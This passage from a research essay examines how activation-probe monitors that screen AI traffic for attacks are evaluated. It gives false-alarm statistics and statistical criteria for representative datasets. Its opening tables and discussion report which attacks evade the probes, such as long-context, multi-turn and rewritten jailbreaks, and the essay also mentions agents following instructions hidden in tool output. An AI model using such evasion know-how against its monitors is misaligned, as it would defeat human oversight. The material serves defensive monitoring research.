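| Test data | Similar data in training | Linear | Attention | Attention, also trained on long prompts | Windowed |
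|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | Yes | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary long prompts | No | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Benign security questions | Yes | 11.4% | 10.1% | 7.0% | 6.7% |
| Benign security conversations | Yes | 8.2% | 3.3% | 4.9% | 11.5% |
| **Missed attacks** | | | | | |
| Short | Yes | 13.7% | 10.0% | 9.4% | 8.6% |
| Several turns | Yes | 63.3% | 35.9% | 29.3% | 26.3% |
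| Long | No | 99.1% | 87.9% | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| Known jailbreaks | No | 70.5% | 2.4% | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| Rewritten by Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 47.6% | 43.4% | 35.5% | 42.5% |

The linear probe fails on long attacks because it averages over all the tokens in a prompt. If 50 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 are harmful, they make up less than 0.01% of the tokens averaged. Using the highest score of any token avoids this problem, but then any one of a benign prompt's 900,000 tokens can trigger a false alarm. One probe of this type caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the ordinary long prompts.

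Kramár and colleagues also tested their probes on public datasets from the collection of Kantamneni and colleagues, with training and test examples from the same source. The attention probe had the highest median AUROC (0.983), slightly above the windowed probe (0.979). A developer choosing by those results would have picked the attention probe, which misses 88% of long attacks.

Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable type of probe and varied training data. Their main comparison changes the training data only by adding long prompts. This made training 22 times as expensive and nearly eliminated missed long attacks, but the windowed probe did almost as well without it. Neither the long prompts nor the windowed probe solved the problem of attacks spread over several turns. Only 41 of the 3,175 training examples were such attacks, so a "yes" in the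 table can mean very little coverage.

Some of the test sets are also small. The published false-alarm rates for benign security conversations are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that there were 61 conversations. The windowed probe's 11.5% would then be 7 false alarms, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 22%. The researchers removed 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks because they contained requests that were also in the short training data, which left 436.

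#### Weights and resampling

Kramár and colleagues chose cut-offs and ranked the probes using a weighted average of the error rates. False alarms on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on benign security questions and conversations 2. They wanted the monitor to almost never flag ordinary users but could accept occasional false alarms about security.

The weights affect the ranking considerably. In an earlier version, missed attacks had a weight of 1, and the attention probe tied for third among all classifiers despite missing 92% of long attacks. With the final weights, it came ninth.

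The advantage of the windowed probe over the attention probe also depends on a single test set. Applying the final weights to the published error rates without the long attacks gives the attention probe the lower error, 4.0% against 4.3%. (With all nine sets, the same calculation gives 7.3% and 4.2%, while the paper reports 3.53% and 2.64%, so its own calculation must differ in some detail.)

The researchers trained each type of probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. To test whether the ranking was reliable, they repeatedly resampled these training runs. The windowed probe beat the attention probe in more than 99.6% of the resamples. This is strong evidence that the result does not depend on a lucky training run, but the researchers did not resample the nine test sets. The windowed probe did better on five of them and worse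 on four, including one where the difference was only 0.01 points, so the 99.6% figure is little evidence that it would do better on another kind of traffic.

### A monitor trained on synthetic conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained their probes only on synthetic conversations. The probes use activations from Llama-3.3-70B to detect situations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. GPT-4o first generated high-stakes and low-stakes situations, then wrote user messages for each in varying tones, lengths, styles and languages. When the researchers had simply asked for examples, certain words revealed the label, so they also removed examples that a classifier based on word counts could classify too easily.

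McKenzie and colleagues tested the probes on six outside datasets with 6,461 examples, including the four that Checkervarty later used for high-stakes situations. The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model used as a monitor. They conclude that neither could work alone where false alarms directly affect users, and recommend probes as a low-compute first filter.

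Real traffic would probably be harder to classify than the test data. GPT-4o rated the test examples from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded those with ratings from 4 to 7 or low confidence, but a deployed monitor has to handle these ambiguous cases. The researchers also balanced every dataset so that half the examples were high-stakes. One dataset has only 86 test examples, 43 of them low-stakes, so a single false alarm gives a false positive rate of 2.3%, which makes it impossible to measure performance at a 1% rate.

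Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the test sources to the training data improved the probes significantly. The synthetic data remained useful even with 256 real examples. Developers could therefore benefit from a small real sample, but half of the 32 examples were high-stakes, and these may be hard to collect. If one message in 10,000 is high-stakes, finding 16 by random sampling means labelling about 160,000 messages.

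### False alarms when harmful requests are rare

Let π be the share of messages that are harmful, *d* the share of those that a probe detects, and *f* its false-alarm rate on benign messages. The share of alarms that are correct is

π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

The single-token probe in *Latent Undertow* detected 97.4% of malicious prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1%, on data from familiar sources. On a test set that is half malicious, 99% of its alarms would be correct. If only one prompt in 10,000 is malicious, a million prompts contain 100 malicious ones, and the probe would detect about 97 of them. It would also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 benign prompts, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

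| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million messages | Correct alarms, if detection stays at 97.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.96% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |

In practice, a stricter cut-off also lowers detection. A second classifier that uses more compute can examine the flagged messages instead. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about half of the final alarms would be correct. But two classifiers often make mistakes on the same messages, so the real figure would probably be lower.

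AUROC is a poor guide to how a probe will perform in deployment because it averages over every cut-off, including many that no company would use. In *Latent Undertow*, ordinary typing errors reduced detection from 97.4% to 85.4% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, while AUROC fell by only 0.55 points. A developer who tested only clean text, or reported only AUROC, would have missed most of this drop in detection.

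A monitor that checks the same task repeatedly has more chances to raise a false alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates that with a 5% false-alarm rate per check, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent checks is 40%. The checks are usually correlated, so the true figure is between 5% and 40%. If the company will interrupt or review whole tasks or conversations, developers therefore need test data that contain whole tasks or conversations.

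### How many benign examples a cut-off needs

Showing that a false-alarm rate is low takes a large sample of benign examples. To find how many independent examples a 95% upper bound requires, we can reuse the earlier calculation for exceptions among datasets, replacing datasets with benign examples and exceptions with false alarms.

| Upper bound on the false-alarm rate | Benign examples needed, with no alarms |
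|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The attention probe of Kramár and colleagues raised no alarms on 812 ordinary long prompts, which puts a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.37% on its false-alarm rate for such prompts. In one experiment, on an agent that uses websites, Gao had only 23 independent benign cases for setting the cut-off. Bounding the false-alarm rate at even 10% takes 29 cases, so Gao set no cut-off.

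These sample sizes are minimums. A probe with a true rate of 0.05% would have only a 22% chance of raising no alarms on 2,995 examples, so a developer who wants to demonstrate a rate below 0.1% should plan for a larger sample. As with related datasets, ten messages from one conversation, or ten long prompts built around the same repository, provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones.

A bound on a probe's false-alarm rate applies only to the kind of traffic the examples came from. Establishing a separate bound of 0.1% for each combination of five languages and three lengths would take about 45,000 benign examples, even if the probe raised no alarms on them.

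Gao also shows how a cut-off can fail on new data. Two monitors predicted whether an agent would follow malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Gao set their cut-offs for a false-alarm rate of 10%, but the rates on the test data were 18.7% and 20.0%. Another probe had an AUROC of 0.92 but detected none of 38 harmful cases at a cut-off intended to give a 5% false-alarm rate. Gao considers 38 cases too few for a firm conclusion about detection.

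### Synthetic data in place of missing traffic

Developers who lack real examples usually ask a language model to write synthetic ones. Checkervarty compared two situations. In the first, the developer knows nothing about the traffic, so the prompt contains only a definition of the property and an example. In the second, the prompt also describes the kinds of conversation the probe will face. The table gives the AUROC of probes trained on 590 synthetic examples, averaged over the four language models that wrote them, and the score of probes trained on real examples from the test sources.

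| Property | Definition only | Kinds of conversation described | Real examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Harmful reply | 0.89 | 0.89 | At least 0.98 |
| Reply follows the instruction | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Knowing what the traffic looks like helped a lot for instructions but hardly at all for harmful replies. Generating more examples did not reliably make up for lacking this knowledge. When Llama-3.3-70B wrote the examples from definition-only prompts, AUROC on instructions fell from 0.78 with 80 examples to 0.71 with 590.

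The choice of model that writes the examples can also matter. With the detailed prompts, examples from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra gave equally good high-stakes probes (both scored 0.93), but on instructions the scores were 0.93 and 0.71, respectively. A developer could not have predicted this gap from the high-stakes results.

In *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, Kirch and colleagues (2026) studied how the method of generating training data affects probes. "Off-policy" responses are those that the monitored model did not produce in its normal behaviour. As Checkervarty reports their findings, the effect varied greatly between behaviours and was greatest for those defined by the intent behind a response rather than its wording. They also suggest that closing a gap between subject areas may require much more varied training data. Synthetic examples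 are therefore riskier for a deception monitor than for one that looks for a recognisable topic.

A synthetic test set can reveal weaknesses, such as failure on long prompts, before any user encounters them. But developers need real samples to check whether their list of conversation types is complete, how common each type is, and whether users write like the language model that generated the test set. If the same model also wrote the training examples, a good score may partly reflect that model's style, which real samples can also help check. Even a small sample can expose a serious mismatch. For example, if a probe flags 10 of 300 random benign messages from users, its false-alarm rate is clearly not 0.1%.

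### Sampling traffic after release

Developers with a product in use can measure false alarms directly. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes language models that screen conversations for dangerous content. On 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, these models increased the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. A sample of this size gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points.

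*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Anthropic system in which a linear probe screens all traffic and a second stage examines what the probe flags. For earlier designs, the researchers had set cut-offs to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They tested the new system on live traffic without affecting users (a "shadow deployment"), and it flagged 0.05% of that traffic.

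When harmful messages are rare, the share of traffic that a probe flags is close to its false-alarm rate, so developers can estimate that rate without labelling any messages. Suppose a probe flags 0.05% of messages and one message in 10,000 is harmful. Correct alarms can account for at most 0.01 percentage points of the flag rate, so the false-alarm rate is between 0.04% and 0.05%.

A probe's measured false-alarm rate can become outdated when the developer updates the model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) finds that harmless updates can shift this rate while AUROC hardly changes, so a check based on AUROC misses most failures. Resetting the cut-off on a trusted set of benign prompts brought the average rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. The paper warns against resetting the cut-off from live traffic, because the share of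 harmful messages may change and attackers can manipulate the traffic. The developer needs to refresh the trusted prompts as users' habits change so that they still resemble current traffic.

Live traffic reveals much less about a probe's detection rate. If 100 of a million messages were harmful, a probe that detects 97.4% of harmful messages would miss only two or three, and finding them would mean reading nearly all the messages it had not flagged. Developers therefore still have to estimate the detection rate from attacks they construct themselves. Cunningham and colleagues used more than 1,700 hours of attempts by people hired to break the system. Such tests can find weaknesses that no existing dataset would reveal, but the testers' attacks are not a random sample of future attacks.

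## Criteria for judging whether a collection is representative

The target population for a deployed monitor is the traffic it will screen. There is no obvious target population for a claim about truth or about which probing method is better, and researchers often call their datasets "diverse" or "representative" instead of defining one. Readers cannot check these descriptions unless the researchers define the terms.

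### Four meanings of "representative"

Kruskal and Mosteller's *Representative sampling* (1979) began a four-part survey of how people use the term. *Statistics and language*, a chapter of an online textbook, counts nine definitions in the series, all common. Four of these matter most for choosing datasets.

| Meaning | The collection it calls for | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Miniature | Each kind of data has the same share as in the target population | Estimating an average, such as a monitor's overall false-alarm rate |
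| Coverage | Every kind that matters is present, whatever its share | Finding the kinds of data on which a probe fails |
| Typical cases | One standard dataset for each kind | Illustrating a method or making a quick first comparison |
| Absence of selection | A rule or a lottery picked the datasets, regardless of how the probes do on them | Calculating honest error margins |

Kruskal and Mosteller also found writers who used the word "representative" only to praise their data. Some researchers still do this. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, read 140 papers that introduced datasets at two machine-learning conferences in 2021. In 93 of the papers, the researchers appealed to coverage, in 25 they appealed to the idea of a sample as a miniature of the population, and in 12 they claimed representativeness without giving a reason.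 One of the 12 described a set of Wikipedia passages as representative of all possible time-sensitive information.

A case chosen as typical can be unrepresentative. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, discuss *Middletown*, a 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana. The researchers wanted a city as representative as possible of American life. They preferred one with few Black and foreign-born residents, admitted that this was unusual for an industrial city, and then left the Black residents out of their results. Short English statements about cities have become a typical dataset for probing truth. They are convenient because they are simple, but their simplicity also makes them unlike most true and false statements.

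Anders Kiaer, the Norwegian statistician who proposed representative sampling in 1895, hoped for a sample that would be an approximate miniature of a whole country. A perfect miniature is impossible because, as Chasalow and Levy point out, it would have to match the population on every variable and every combination of variables, including those nobody measured. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman avoided the problem by calling the sampling method representative instead of the sample. Under the theory that grew from his work, a survey may include some groups far more often than others, provided the statistician knows everyone's chance of selection and can correct for it with weights.

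### Why covering rare kinds distorts an average

Suppose a monitor's traffic is 98% ordinary chat, 1% code and 1% medical text, with false-alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 9% respectively. The overall false-alarm rate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.01 × 5% + 0.01 × 9% = 1.12%. A test set with equal numbers of each kind covers the variety of traffic well, but its false-alarm rate would be 5%, more than four times the monitor's overall rate.

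Weighting the three rates by their shares of traffic removes the distortion. It costs some precision, as a test with 1,000 messages shows.

| Test set | Chat, code, medical | Standard error of the overall rate | Standard error of the medical rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miniature | 980, 10, 10 | 0.33 points | 9.0 points |
| Even, then weighted | 334, 333, 333 | 0.53 points | 1.6 points |

The miniature has only ten medical messages, so it gives almost no information about the rate on medical text. The even set measures that rate well and gives a usable, though less precise, overall rate. Researchers who know the shares can therefore include enough of the rare kinds and still report a representative average. If they don't know the shares, they should report the three rates separately.

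Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard found a related conflict in training data. They predicted Californians' incomes from US census data, using either the full training set of 156,532 people or samples a fifth of that size. One sample was a miniature that reproduced the proportions of 54 groups defined by age, sex and race. They drew one coverage sample by favouring people unlike their nearest neighbours in the data, and another with a determinantal point process, which tends to pick people who differ from one another.

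They measured the diversity of a sample by its Shannon entropy, *C* = −Σ *s_i* log *s_i*, where *s_i* is the share of category *i*. Entropy is zero when everyone is in the same category and highest when all shares are equal. For the nine race categories, the maximum is 2.20.

| Training data | Diversity of race | Mean squared error on the population |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | – | 0.7912 |
| Miniature | 1.184 | 0.7915 |
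| Coverage, favouring unusual people | 1.820 | 0.8321 |
| Coverage, determinantal point process | 1.939 | 0.7989 |

The miniature did practically as well as the full data, while the sample of unusual people had a 5% larger error. But the most diverse sample did less than 1% worse, so how much variety hurts performance depends a lot on how researchers obtain it. The sample of unusual people did have an advantage, since predictions based on it differed least between White and Native American people with the same income.

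### Defining the population and its dimensions

Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It*, examined what "diversity" means in 135 image and text datasets. They recommend three steps from measurement theory in the social sciences: define the concept, choose a measurable indicator of it, and evaluate whether the measurement captures it. Their taxonomy distinguishes five meanings of diversity, including the content of the data, the demographics of the people in it and the background of the annotators, according to *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026). A collection can be diverse in only some of these senses, as when twenty datasets cover twenty topics but the same three students annotated all of them.

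The target population for a collection of probing datasets should be defined specifically enough to exclude some datasets. For example, "yes-or-no questions about English texts of up to 1,000 tokens" lets a critic check whether a particular dataset belongs, while "a wide range of tasks" is too vague to exclude any.

Educational testing has a long tradition of the next step. A test has content validity if its questions cover the subject in suitable proportions. Before anyone writes a question, the test's developers draw up a blueprint, a table of topics and skills with the number of questions for each. Experts then judge the finished questions. In 1975 the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed summarising their opinions as

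CVR = (*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2)

where *N* is the number of experts and *n* the number who call a question essential. If eight out of ten do, the ratio is 0.6, and if half do, it is zero.

The same procedure would suit a collection on truth. The 18 datasets in *How well do truth probes generalise?* included film reviews and news topics, where a "true" example is a text with the correct category attached. Experts would disagree about whether these are tests of truth. If the ratio were low, readers would know that poor transfer to such a dataset might come from its definition of truth rather than the probe.

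A blueprint for probes lists the dimensions that could affect the result, such as language, length, format, topic, author and label source. Each combination of values is a cell, and counting filled and empty cells gives a simple measure of coverage. An empty cell doesn't matter if its combination never occurs in the population. If the combination does occur, the conclusion doesn't extend to it.

The number of cells grows too fast to fill them all. Four dimensions with three values each already give 81. However, nine datasets are enough to include every pair of values:

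| Dataset | Language | Length | Format | Author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | Short | Plain text | Person |
| 2 | English | Medium | Dialogue | Tested model |
| 3 | English | Long | Table | Another model |
| 4 | Chinese | Short | Dialogue | Another model |
| 5 | Chinese | Medium | Table | Person |
| 6 | Chinese | Long | Plain text | Tested model |
| 7 | Arabic | Short | Table | Tested model |
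| 8 | Arabic | Medium | Plain text | Another model |
| 9 | Arabic | Long | Dialogue | Person |

Every pair of values from different settings occurs somewhere in these nine rows. Testing on them would therefore catch a probe that fails on all Arabic tables, but not one that fails only on long Arabic tables, because no row combines all three values. Software testers use the same kind of design because many faults depend on only one or two settings.

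Researchers who have a sample from the population can also compare its distribution with the collection's. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard mention the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 90% of the test texts but only 40% of the population's texts have fewer than 500 tokens, the statistic is at least 0.5. Such a comparison covers one dimension at a time, so a collection could match the population in length and in language and still contain no long texts in Chinese.

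### Sources, difficulty and labels

Filled cells are less informative if their datasets come from the same source. Computing the entropy *C* over the datasets' sources gives a quick check, and *e* raised to the power *C* gives the equivalent number of equally used sources. If one source supplies nine of ten datasets and another supplies the tenth, the result is 1.4, although there are two sources.

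The entropy treats any two sources as completely different. The Vendi score, one of the diversity measures listed in *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, takes similarity into account. It requires a table of the similarity between each pair of datasets, with 1 for identical ones, and calculates the entropy from the table's eigenvalues. Four datasets with nothing in common score 4. If two of them are identical and the others have nothing in common with them or each other, the score is about 2.8.

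For comparing probing methods, two datasets are similar if the same methods do well on both. Researchers could measure this by correlating the methods' results on the two datasets. They would need results for many methods, because with only six, a diversity score based on these correlations cannot exceed five, however varied the datasets are.

The datasets should also vary in difficulty. If the simplest probe is already nearly perfect on a dataset, no other method can do much better, and a dataset on which every probe scores 0.5 is equally uninformative. A histogram of the simplest probe's scores reveals both problems. Researchers should still be careful about removing easy datasets. These datasets do little to show which method is better, but they help show how often the choice of method matters, so removing them would exaggerate the typical difference between methods.

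Instance-space analysis, which Kate Smith-Miles and colleagues developed for comparing algorithms, gives a more detailed picture:

1. Describe each dataset by measurable features, such as text length, class balance, number of examples and the simplest probe's score.
2. Project these features onto a two-dimensional map, so that datasets with similar features lie close together.
3. Colour the map by which method wins, and mark the regions where each does well.
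4. Look for empty regions that real problems could occupy, and find or generate datasets to fill them.

Mapping results by dataset features might show that method A's average lead comes only from short texts. The map includes only features someone thought to measure, so it cannot reveal a gap in language coverage if language was not measured.

Labels take the most work to check. Relabelling 200 random examples is usually enough to detect a serious problem. If the new labels disagree with the old ones on 10% of the examples, the margin of error is about four percentage points. Relabelling would not have revealed the full stops that marked the AI texts, so researchers should also search for superficial cues.

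### Selection, weights and dropped datasets

The easiest way to rule out selection by results is to fix the list of datasets before training any probes. Researchers can publish a rule, such as including all English text-classification datasets in a public repository that had more than 1,000 downloads on a certain date, and record the reason for each exclusion. If the collection already exists, they can calculate how strongly the omitted datasets would have to favor the other method to change the result. Suppose method A beats method B by an average of 0.01 on 40 datasets, and the researchers discarded 10 others. B would need an average lead of 0.04 on those 10 to cancel A's advantage, which is unlikely if B never led by more than 0.02 on the published datasets.

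A simple average gives every dataset the same weight, so a group of 20 similar datasets counts 20 times as much as a single dataset unlike the others. That is reasonable if the group makes up the same share of the target population as it does of the collection, but it rarely does. Researchers who do not know the right weights can calculate the average in two or three defensible ways, for example by weighting each dataset equally, then each source, then each topic. If the methods being compared rank the same each way, the choice of weights matters little.

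The last check is to leave out each dataset in turn and recalculate the conclusion, then do the same with each family of datasets. This takes almost no compute because, unlike the leave-one-dataset-out test of a probe, it requires no retraining. If removing one dataset changes the conclusion, the conclusion depends on that dataset. Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because the check cannot show the effect of datasets that were never in the collection.

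### How three collections were built

The largest survey of probing practice suggests that researchers who study probing methods test them on an especially narrow range of tasks. Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Holmes*, searched about 28,000 papers from 2015 to August 2023 and found 274 that probed language models for linguistic knowledge. (Waldis also led the study of arguments on eight topics.) Together the 274 papers covered 289 tasks and 161 models, but individual papers covered few of either:

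- Only three models had been the subject of more than 20% of the tasks. BERT alone accounted for 72%.
- Only one task, identifying parts of speech, had results for more than 20% of the models, and even that reached just 23%.
- The papers about probing methods used only 36 tasks and 24 models between them.
- Large recent models and those trained to follow instructions were almost entirely missing.

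Chasalow and Levy describe a similar pattern in biology, where much research relies on a few model organisms such as the fruit fly. Researchers choose them because they are simple and accessible, but those qualities can make them unlike other organisms. Early probing research relied on BERT and parts of speech in the same way.

To fill the gaps, Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues assembled 208 datasets on 66 linguistic phenomena, an average of about three each. They sorted the phenomena into five types: word structure, sentence structure, meaning, reasoning and discourse (how sentences fit together in a longer text). A reader can check whether a phenomenon is missing, which is hard to do with a plain list of datasets.

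Results on 59 models show why the mix of task types matters. Model rankings on one type had an average correlation of only 0.55 with rankings on another. Training models to follow instructions raised their win rate against other models by about 10% on word structure but lowered it by 3% on meaning. With only grammar tasks, this training would have appeared to clearly improve linguistic knowledge, while with only meaning tasks it would have appeared slightly harmful.

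*Holmes* represents English linguistic phenomena quite well but provides little evidence about how probes transfer. All its datasets are in English, its probes read only the last layer, and its standard tests use held-out examples from the same source as the training data. Its developers acknowledge most of these limits.

A wider collection of datasets can change how far one model leads another. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), by Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI, introduced CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. The researchers first compared linear probes on CLIP and on earlier models using an existing suite of 12 datasets, where the best CLIP model led by an average of 2.6 points. They argued that the suite favoured tasks similar to ImageNet, and added 15 datasets on abilities such as reading text in images, recognising emotions and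 identifying where a photograph was taken. Across all 27 datasets, the average lead was 5 points. If the closest competitor was the same in both comparisons, the average lead on the 15 added datasets was about 7 points.

SimCLRv2, which learned from images without labels, did worse than BiT-M on the 12 datasets but better on the wider suite of 27. This reversal is more convincing evidence of a gap in the old suite than CLIP's larger lead, because Radford and colleagues had no stake in either model. They admit that they assembled the 27 somewhat haphazardly while developing CLIP, and that the suite and the model had adapted to each other. They had also created two of the new datasets. Their suite has better coverage than the old one but does not meet the criterion of absence of selection.

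The third collection is part of *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues built to compare sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Its probing section has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five areas: the professions of people in short biographies, Amazon reviews, programming languages, news topics and the language of parliamentary speeches. This design is practical for taking the same measurement on hundreds of SAEs. But all the tasks in one area use similar texts, so for a claim about probing in general, the collection is closer to five datasets than to 35. Most of the tasks also involve classifying a text by topic or type, and none involves judging whether a statement is true or a request is harmful.

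### An audit of the 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues list the source of every dataset in their collection, so readers can apply the criteria themselves. The counts below come from that list.

| Criterion | The collection |
|---|---|
| Target population | Not defined beyond a diverse set of yes-or-no tasks |
| Filled cells | Many topics; texts of 5 to 1,024 tokens; facts, grammar, emotions, ethics and types of document |
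| Empty cells | More than two classes, numerical labels, longer texts, and answers written by the probed model |
| Sources | 27, two of which supply 53 of the datasets |
| Difficulty | Varied, but 19 of the 46 datasets with published pooled results are saturated |
| Labels | Defects known in two datasets |
| Selection | Gathered for other purposes, with some discarded |
| Weights | Every dataset counts equally |

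#### Sources and families

One paper by Gurnee and colleagues supplied 30 datasets, and another by Gurnee and Tegmark supplied 23. The entropy of the sources is 2.58, which corresponds to 13 equally used sources. Of the 30 datasets from the first paper, 21 involve detecting whether a text contains a particular two-word phrase, such as "credit card" or "blood pressure". These 21 tasks make up 19% of the collection and therefore 19% of every average, while toxicity and hate speech together have three tasks, or 3%.

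Counting citations can also fail to show that two datasets share text. SST-2, a standard dataset of film-review sentences labelled as positive or negative, is built from reviews that Pang and Lee published in 2005. The collection includes SST-2 through one source and Pang and Lee's reviews through another, so the two datasets overlap. Seven more tasks come from *SAEBench*, so a method that does well on both the collection and *SAEBench* has succeeded partly on the same data.

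How much the overlap between datasets matters depends on the conclusion. If two tasks from one source had a correlation of 0.5, the design effect would make the 113 datasets equivalent to about 14 independent ones. Grouping them by shared texts instead, as far as their names allow, gives about 40 groups, equivalent to 29 independent datasets. Either number is enough to support the main finding that last-token SAE probes do worse on average, which would have needed only about nine. The overlap weakens claims about exceptions more. Finding no exceptions in 14 independent datasets would put an upper limit of 19% on their share, compared with 2.6% for 113.

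#### Labels, lengths and test sizes

Kantamneni and colleagues chose yes-or-no labels because researchers usually think of an SAE latent as either active or inactive. Gurnee and Tegmark had studied how models represent places and dates, which have numerical values. The collection reduces the places to yes-or-no questions, such as whether an address is in Brooklyn or whether a town is in the Chicago time zone. SAE probes might do better or worse at predicting a latitude, but the collection can't be used to test this.

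The 1,024-token limit removes the beginning of longer texts. This keeps the text closest to the last token, which the probe reads, but a long article may lose the headline or opening paragraph that made its topic clear. The limit is also far below the 900,000 tokens of the long prompts in the tests on Gemini.

The smallest test sets have about 100 examples. If half of them are positive, an AUROC of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.03, compared with 0.007 on a set of average size. Two probes tested on the same examples share much of this noise, so the difference between their AUROCs is more precise than these errors suggest, but a lead of 0.01 on one of the smallest datasets is still weak evidence that one probe is better.

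#### Discarded datasets

The datasets are numbered from 5 to 163, with 46 numbers unused. Some of these presumably belonged to datasets the researchers discarded, and it would be useful to know whether they did so before or after training probes.

Discarding datasets could hardly have changed the main result. In the pooled experiments, last-token SAE probes trailed by an average of 0.015, with a standard deviation of 0.018 between datasets. If the same deficit held for all 113 datasets, 46 discarded datasets would have had to favour SAE probes by an average of 0.037 to cancel it. An average so far from the published results is very unlikely unless the researchers discarded datasets because SAE probes did well on them, and they had little reason to do that because they hoped to find an advantage for SAE probes. The 30 datasets from the largest source could account for the whole deficit only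 if SAE probes trailed by an average of 0.057 on them.

#### What the collection supports

The collection strongly supports the claim that, for the two models and the SAEs in the study, last-token SAE probes are on average no better than ordinary probes for yes-or-no questions about fairly short English texts.

The collection supports a rough estimate of how often SAE probes win, but that estimate would change with the mix of tasks. The 21 phrase tasks are the relevant ones for a user who mainly wants to detect phrases, and a user interested in medical documents has six tasks from two sources.

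For most properties, the collection contains only one dataset or one family, so a high score does not show that the network represents the property in general. Sentiment has better coverage, with film reviews, product reviews and tweets. The only evidence about unfamiliar data comes from the eight shifted test sets.

The collection provides little evidence about monitors. Only the toxicity task comes from real conversations between users and a chatbot, and no task includes jailbreaks, prompt injections or deceptive answers by the model, which many monitors have to detect. The researchers never claimed to cover these cases, but someone who cites "113 datasets" in favour of a particular monitor would be relying on a collection that contains hardly any of the kind of data the monitor is meant for.

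### When there is no population to sample from

One could object that all these criteria assume a complete list of probing tasks. Unlike a country's residents, probing tasks have no such list, and people can always invent new ones. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), on software for safety-critical uses, states that if the distribution of a population is unknown, nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents it.

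A collection of tasks cannot be called a miniature of the population of probing tasks, because that population has no defined proportions for the collection to match. A statement such as "SAE probes win on 9% of probing tasks" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies which tasks.

To judge coverage, researchers need a list of the kinds of dataset that matter, but they don't need to know what share of the population each kind makes up. They can defend the list and extend it when a critic finds an omission. They can also avoid selective sampling by drawing at random from a population that can be fully listed, such as all the text-classification datasets in one public repository on a given day. A random sample of 50 would support ordinary confidence intervals, although the estimate would describe the datasets people have published, which differ from the problems they face.

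The remaining option is to limit the claim to the range of data tested. Chasalow and Levy note that researchers can ask what their data represent, as well as whether a sample represents its target population. The 113 datasets represent yes-or-no tasks on short English texts that researchers had already found interesting enough to publish. A narrower claim is safer but less useful, and readers will tend to extend it anyway. Researchers can test such an extension by predicting the result on a kind of data outside the collection before running the experiment. One successful prediction for a task with numerical labels would be better evidence about such tasks than results on another ten yes-or-no datasets.

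Some claims depend much less on sampling. Chasalow and Levy describe a dispute among epidemiologists, some of whom argue that opinion polls need representative samples but studies of causes do not. Likewise, tracing the failure on French text to the "living room" latent did not require a survey of probing tasks. But to estimate how many other latents are tied to one language, researchers need a sample of latents and languages chosen without knowing the result.
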